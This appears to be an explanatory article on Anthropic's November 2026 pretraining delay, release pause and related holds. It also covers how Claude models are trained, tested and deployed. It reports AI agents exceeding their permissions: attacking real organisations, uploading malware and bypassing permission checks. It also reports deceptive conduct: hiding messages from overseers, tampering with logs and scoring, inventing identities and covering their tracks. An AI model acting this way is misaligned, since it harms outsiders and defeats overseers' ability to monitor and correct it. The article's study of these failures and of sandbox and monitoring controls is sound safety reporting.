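# Anthropic's six-week delay of its next Claude model and its pause on new releases, November 2026

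## How a Claude model gets from training to public release

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next generation of Claude models. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay is to training, not to the launch of a finished model. Amodei also disclosed a separate pause on the general release of new models and gave no end date for it, in a passage that Johnson quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

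Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) called this the largest initial public offering on record. Its most powerful public models in late 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November. They are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest capability any company has reached. Both are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

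### Pretraining and the weights

A new model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. During pretraining, thousands of chips run a vast body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. By the end, the weights hold everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions before the current ones, on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Their *System Card* (2026), the document in which Anthropic reports the models' abilities, tests and risks, gives June 2026 as the date of their newest knowledge. Anthropic released them on 1 September, at most three months after the date of the newest training data, though pretraining may have begun well before June.

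Until pretraining starts, the company can still change almost everything, including the data, the size of the model, the computers it will run on and the security around them. Once pretraining is under way, the company can stop the run or go back to an earlier saved copy, but changing the underlying data may mean paying to redo much of the work.

Unlike the other choices, security must be in place before training ends. Developers save copies of the weights, called snapshots, during training, and each snapshot is a working model of some quality. A thief who took one straight after pretraining would have a model not yet trained to refuse harmful requests, and even a later one could be retrained to drop its refusals and run without the filters that Anthropic places around its own service. Anthropic could not recall or monitor a stolen copy. The company therefore restricts who can reach its models.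 Its Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, lists two-party controls, under which one person cannot get access alone, along with checks on each user and multifactor authentication.

### Reinforcement learning and other later training

A newly pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Developers turn it into one through a second round of training, often called post-training. In one part, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or answering a question, and an automatic process adjusts its weights according to how the attempts score. Other parts train the model on examples of good answers or towards a written set of values. Anthropic calls its set Claude's constitution.

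Developers do most of the work on alignment at this stage. Alignment is how far a model does what its developers and users intend and keeps to the values its developers trained it to hold. Developers can still change a good deal. If a model learns to cheat on a task because the scoring rewards cheating, they can fix the scoring and train again. They can also make several versions of one model. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version, which lets testers measure what the model can do without safeguards.

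### Safety testing

Anthropic evaluates snapshots of a model while it is still being trained, and looks at the trend across them as well as at the version it may release. Some tests are automatic, while others involve people working with the model. In what Anthropic calls an uplift trial, scientists try to complete a difficult and potentially dangerous planning task using the model, and experts then judge how much it helped.

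The results can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the figures for Mythos 5.2 from a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the model replaced 15 working days of work, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable Anthropic model. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. So the model saved experts a lot of time on plans that graders did not expect to work, and someone at Anthropic had to decide how dangerous that was. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, thinks such decisions come down to "vibes", though mostly good ones.

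Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026, that its judgements of capability relied increasingly on subjective assessment. It also wrote that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

Outside organizations also test the models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit evaluator. After a bad result, the company can train the model further, add safeguards, restrict access, or hold off on releasing it.

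### Internal deployment

Anthropic's own staff and systems use a new model before customers do, a stage called internal deployment. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before widespread internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. The system card appeared six weeks later, on 7 April, according to a summary page titled *Claude Mythos Preview*.

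Those weeks are valuable to the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as 3 times. A model in internal use may therefore already be helping to build the next one.

A model may also do damage while staff are using it internally. They use these models as agents that can run programs, edit files and start copies of themselves to share the work. Monitoring of internal use caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic put the total at under 0.01% of monitored outputs and found that the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no aim of its own. The finding about motive is more reassuring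 than the rate, because one in ten thousand can still be many cases at a company that uses its models all day, and the figure excludes any that monitoring missed.

Harm can begin even earlier, during testing, if the model can reach systems outside the test environment. Gangwar notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software.

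At this stage Anthropic can still limit which staff use the model, what it can access and how closely people monitor it. It can also replace the model with a better-trained snapshot. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently limited staff use of one frontier model, delaying its full internal deployment while testing continued and the company strengthened its controls.

### Restricted release and general release

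Anthropic next releases some models to selected organisations only. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and later to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose to restrict the release; its safety policy did not require it. A restricted release lets the company learn from real use by customers it can identify and whose access it can withdraw individually.

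General release makes a model available to all customers. It can happen at the same time as restricted release, as when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small vetted group on the same day in June 2026. The two products differ mainly in the filters around them.

The main filters are misuse classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged requests were harmless.

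Setting a classifier to flag more requests stops more attackers but also blocks more ordinary work by security engineers and biologists. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to keep blocking some harmless requests because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor and the company was still working on making the classifiers harder to trick.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the safeguards that distinguish them must be outside the weights. Anthropic can therefore adjust a classifier after launch without retraining the model, and it pays outside researchers to look for weaknesses. It can also withdraw a released model, since customers use Claude through Anthropic's service and do not hold the weights. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that government directives have led to Fable and Mythos models being withdrawn before.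 Neither adjusting a classifier nor withdrawing a model undoes help that the model has already given to an attacker. A classifier also offers no protection against someone who has stolen the weights.

### Where a company can place a hold

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. The risk of losing control of a model, he argues, depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Because these causes arise at different stages, the timing of a hold matters a great deal.

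| Hold, in order of time | What exists by then | Risks it can reduce | Risks it cannot reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Plans, data and computers, but no new weights | Theft and poor alignment of the coming model, if the company uses the time to improve security and training methods | Misuse, theft or misbehaviour of models the company already has |
| Before internal use | Trained weights and test versions | Damage by the model on company systems; its early use in building a successor | Theft of the weights; harm during testing |
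| Before general release | A model that staff, and perhaps selected organisations, already use | Misuse by the wider public | Theft of the weights; harm during internal use; misuse through the selected organisations |

Amodei's announcement contains an example of each: the six-week delay to pretraining, the limits on internal use of one model, and the open-ended pause on general release. Anyone who saw only Nolan's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), would probably put the six-week delay in the bottom row, but it belongs in the top row.

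A hold before pretraining is the only kind that happens before there are new weights to steal. It does much less to slow the growth of AI capabilities, because research and work on existing models continue in the meantime. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has tried to model the effect. Its median estimate, given in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), is that a six-week delay to one pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The group suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

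A narrower form of the hold before internal use lets staff work with a new model but bars them, for a set time, from using it to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try this for 14 days. Lifland estimates that applying such a waiting period to every new model from now on would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, longer than the delay to pretraining would. The forecasting model behind these estimates has wide margins of error, so the difference between days and weeks is more informative than either number.

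## Incidents, warnings and criticism before the announcement, July to November 2026

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the pretraining delay, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). But during hacking exercises in the preceding months, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked real computer systems and, in one case, real people. The most serious incident helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down, and he argued for that in September. By November Anthropic also faced critics who thought its own work was making AI more dangerous.

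### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it practice break-ins. In a common type, called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of data on a simulated network and the model has to retrieve it. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should keep it from reaching real systems. Testers usually switch off the misuse classifiers to measure what the model could do without them, so if the sandbox fails, few safeguards remain to stop the model from hacking real systems over the internet.

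According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, while the company was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. Many copies of a model worked at once as agents in separate sandboxes. For many of the tasks, OpenAI had given them no internet access and no way to contact one another. On 12 May one agent left a note in Artifactory, a service from which the agents installed software, asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Other agents came across such notes and began using Artifactory as a message board. Two weeks later an agent discovered how to make Artifactory, which had internet access, send requests on its behalf.

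An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company restarted its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, this time with messages encoded in directory names.

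The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and some may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July one found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, exposed on the public internet. Over the next few days the agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of the company's private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company said the events had not affected its customers' data or its products.

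Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the models' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

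All this effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym's scoring program did not check whether a model had used the intended flaw. The agents had read online that the program made this check, so they thought the flag alone would not be enough. Some agents noticed that they might be acting wrongly. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but might still produce the solution. Another paused because it should not harm real infrastructure, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

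OpenAI blamed its training as well as its sandboxes. When it reviewed one training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had reinforced them. It called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the model's weights, tightened its sandboxes and delayed some of its training.

### Break-ins by Claude

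OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all three test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online.

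Claude Opus 4.7 did the most harm. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared a name with a real website, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

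Claude Mythos 5 took more steps, which led to the Python library mentioned earlier. It had found setup instructions telling a made-up company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's computers would install it. It needed an email address to upload the package, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried to get a free number, then tried to find money to pay for one, and finally found a suitable free email provider.

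The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. Claude's hidden code sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that someone had staged the whole environment, because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections and the computers gave the year as 2026. The organisations and the date were both real.

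An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It later identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise and stopped. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic initially thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude was doing its assigned task and had some reason to believe that nothing was real. The company also noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warned that three uncontrolled cases were weak evidence. The open connection explains how Claude reached real systems, but it does little to explain why Opus 4.7 carried on in four runs out of four after recognising that its target was real.

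Anthropic's count was also too low. In August, while assembling records for an outside review by METR, staff found a set of runs that the first search had missed. They included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan flagged and found nothing else of similar severity.

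### The UK AI Security Institute's report on Mythos 5

When Anthropic published its July findings, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was already investigating an incident of its own. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

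In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files directly, some of which contained harmful code. In a small version of OpenAI's message board, one agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

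AISI found that no harm had resulted. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being careful.

This time AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had seen no need to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, which may have led the agents to try riskier methods. In others the agent had all the instructions it needed and still targeted outsiders. AISI accepted some of the blame for being slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and for having no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

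AISI and Anthropic both published reports on the case on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

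AISI (2026) added in its own summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that attacks were no less frequent when researchers told the model outright that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore probably did not decide whether it attacked. This weakens the more comforting explanation of the July break-ins, that Claude did harm mainly because it was mistaken about where it was. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

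Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic had revised its view of the July break-ins by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) still described a failure of operational security, but it also named two alignment failures that Anthropic had described in earlier models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence in whatever way lets it keep a convenient belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task.

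Anthropic had paused hacking tests of unreleased models and restarted them with new controls. A classifier now monitors for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to commit to keeping test environments offline by default, confirming that each task is solvable and monitoring runs as they happen. The practices also include phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

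Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. Flawed tasks can teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of it. In April, the company had frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings that tasks were flawed.

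To find out what such tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of them. In simulations that drew partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran several of its public models through the same hacking simulations, and none behaved as badly. So reward hacking can produce this kind of recklessness, though Anthropic claimed only that it had probably contributed to what happened in July. If that is right, the next model could learn the same behaviour unless Anthropic repairs the tasks before training on them.

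Anthropic had begun work on security in April, when it concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, separately from the transfers that Amodei announced in November. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. By Anthropic's own account, the effort overlooked testing, especially testing by outside partners, during which the July break-ins happened.

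On 9 October Anthropic published a broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on its *Alignment* page. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

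One of these cases dated from July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so reckless shortcuts were not limited to its most powerful models.

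### Amodei's first essay

Anthropic's August post had distinguished two kinds of pacing. A single company can put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, or the whole field can agree on rules that stop competitors from undercutting one another. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had recently signed a letter calling for coordination across the field. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) also argued for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to continue training models but slow the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up.

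Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought that, left unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

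The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei described the agents as a fanatically devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and sacrificed its own members for the group's success. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable, similarly misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

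In OpenAI's slightly less dramatic account, some agents did put the group ahead of their own tasks, but the agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. OpenAI says they attacked Hugging Face to improve their chances of passing the test.

Amodei's forecast also depends on capabilities continuing to grow quickly while alignment stays about as bad as it was in July. The second condition is less certain, because companies began changing their training and monitoring straight after the incidents, and AISI later found that newer Claude models attacked less often. Still, one careless company with a capable enough model would be enough for the forecast to come true, and OpenAI's own team had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in but had not understood them.

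Amodei also had to explain why he was now asking for something he had thought made little sense in 2023. That year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called on companies to pause the training of the most powerful models. He objected that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Studying the models of 2023 to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks.

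The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that matter, so researchers can study the real problem. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training tasks, for example, needed a model capable of breaking out of a sandbox. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The argument is reasonable, but it sets a demanding standard for any delay, because the extra time is only as useful as the work done in it.

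He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step straight away.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors can raise legal problems.
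- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not think Amodei was the person to manage them. Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei did ask governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere. His other two steps also depend on governments, but in September the only part of the plan in force was a promise Anthropic had made about itself.

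### The threshold for AI research

New evidence for the first of Amodei's two worries emerged in November. According to Constantin, Anthropic said a few weeks before the pretraining delay was announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. The threshold is part of the company's safety policy, which names levels of ability that call for extra caution.

At METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the usual speed, the company would complete more than eleven months of research in six. Models would not necessarily improve that much faster, because training them also takes computing power. But in September Amodei had described a process that was "starting to happen", and two months later his company had formally acknowledged a large effect on its own work.

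### Criticism around the stock-market listing

Anthropic had once counted the safety community as its closest ally, but some people who had long worried about AI safety took that kind of acceleration as a reason to oppose the company. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that some of them argued it had pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

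Criticism peaked around the listing on 19 November. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a statement saying that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over concerns about AI safety.

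Amodei answers such critics with a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that when a company at the frontier shows that careful practices are possible, competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. In his November essay, he wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

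He conceded the critics' central point that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that a halt would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believed that companies could build AI safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

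The dispute therefore depends on whether Anthropic's example improves other companies more than its models speed them up, and both effects are hard to measure. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence for the first, though he has more reason than anyone to believe it. The research threshold is evidence for the second, at least inside Anthropic. The two sides had moved closer on recursive self-improvement than the protest might suggest. The protesters wanted a ban, and eleven days after the protest Amodei asked Congress for a legal limit.

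## What Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026

Amodei disclosed the measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on his own website. It outlines a federal law on frontier AI and then lists what Anthropic has already done voluntarily along the same lines. Amodei called these actions "first steps" and wrote that the company hoped to formalise them over time. Some add people or protections, such as the transfer of more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Four hold something back:

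| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training for its next model | November, when pretraining was due to begin | January at the earliest |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | "Recently" | When the misuse classifiers are good enough; no date |
| Limit on internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Not given | Not given; possibly already over |
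| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | When Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" | 14 days later |

Anthropic decides when each hold starts and ends. Amodei wrote "we" and did not say who at the company made the decisions. According to Johnson, evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic. They are well placed to notice if the company breaks its terms, but the announced terms do not require their agreement.

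### The pretraining delay

StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced Amodei's passage on the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

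Developers do most alignment work after pretraining, so the delay's connection with alignment is not obvious. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that gives part of the explanation, which is that Anthropic is cleaning up both the pretraining data and the reinforcement learning tasks. The data must be ready before the run begins. The tasks could in principle wait, but a later start gives Anthropic more time to repair the flawed ones before the new model trains on them.

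Amodei did not name the model, and he gave months but no days. A delay of exactly six weeks could end in January only if Anthropic had planned to start on or after 20 November. If it had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be almost nine weeks even if it started on 1 January. Either way, Amodei was reporting a decision the company had already made.

The starting date could also be later than January. Amodei wrote, in a passage Johnson quotes, that Anthropic would wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He set no public test, such as a target for the share of flawed training tasks, that would have let outsiders judge whether the company was ready. He reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were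 or how many remain.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" but added in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and "will allow us to make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Researchers normally test ideas on small models before committing to a large, expensive run. Any improvements they find in those six weeks can be used in the run that starts in January, so the model may turn out better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

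One LessWrong reader, Archimedes, asked whether this was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that someone inside the company would expose it if it were false. Anthropic seems to have newer models at a late stage, because it has pushed back some launches. That makes the suspicion reasonable, but it is not evidence that the company never meant to start in November. The embedded evaluators could probably settle the question by checking the original training schedule.

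### The release pause

In the passage on releases, which Johnson also quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The reason for the pause concerns the filters applied to finished models, not how Anthropic trains the next one.

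Amodei gave no starting date for the pause here either. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, so the pause had lasted at most three weeks when he disclosed it, unless Anthropic made an exception for that model.

The pause is to end once Anthropic has better classifiers, but Amodei did not say how much better they must be. A usable standard would have to state at least how many dangerous requests the classifiers may miss and how many harmless ones they may block. Without a limit on blocked harmless requests, Anthropic could end the pause quickly by setting the classifiers to flag far more, though it has a commercial reason not to block paying customers' work.

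As worded, the pause covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. Staff can also keep using the models, and customers keep access to those already released. Amodei wrote that the pause had pushed back "some model launches", but he did not name the models or give their planned launch dates.

### The limit on internal deployment

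Amodei described this measure in one sentence of the same passage, writing that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He did not say who could still use the model, what for, or why the company had limited it. He wrote in the past tense, so the limit may have ended before he published the essay.

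The limit sounds broader than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February, because the company was improving its controls as well as examining the model. But the company didn't say how long the limit lasted, so it could have been days or weeks.

From Amodei's wording, the model could be one whose launch Anthropic has pushed back or one it has since released. He gave different reasons for the two holds. Better classifiers protect against customers who misuse a model, while better internal monitoring and controls protect mainly against what the model itself might do, or what someone on the staff might do with it. But a single new model could easily raise both concerns. The sentence clearly rules out only the model due to start pretraining in January, since staff cannot use a model that does not exist yet.

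### The 14-day waiting period

Amodei presented only the fourth measure as a plan for the future. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives researchers some time to study each model before it helps to build the next.

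It is also the only hold with a fixed length. It ends after 14 days, whatever researchers have found by then. To hold the model back any longer, Anthropic would have to use another measure, such as a limit on internal deployment.

In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a delay of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. He acknowledged that Anthropic's own delay was much shorter, but said that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and that the company might lengthen it over time. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributed the shorter delay to pressure from investors and competitors.

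Two weeks is enough for many planned tests, but it is less likely to be enough to find problems that nobody is looking for. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it did not find the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August. Better monitoring should shorten such delays, but these cases support the longer period that Amodei wants from lawmakers.

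The rule's effect could depend heavily on two phrases, "after training" and "aimed at improving the capabilities". If the ban begins only when training ends, Anthropic would also need a rule for early versions of a model, which staff may use before then, as they did with Mythos Preview. The second phrase still allows safety research, but safety research overlaps with work on capabilities. For example, a model that repairs faulty scoring in reinforcement learning tasks makes its successor less likely to cheat and probably also better at the tasks. Anthropic will have to decide such cases itself, along with which models count as advancing the frontier.

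### How news reports differed

Most of the confusion in the coverage was about what the six weeks applied to. Lotz at Axios, Ortutay at the Associated Press, and TechCrunch all reported a delay to training, as the essay does. The Reuters report also distinguished between all four measures.

Constantin, writing in The Next Web, also reported a delay to pretraining and described the release pause separately. But in one version of the headline, the next model slipped to January, which a hurried reader could mistake for a launch date.

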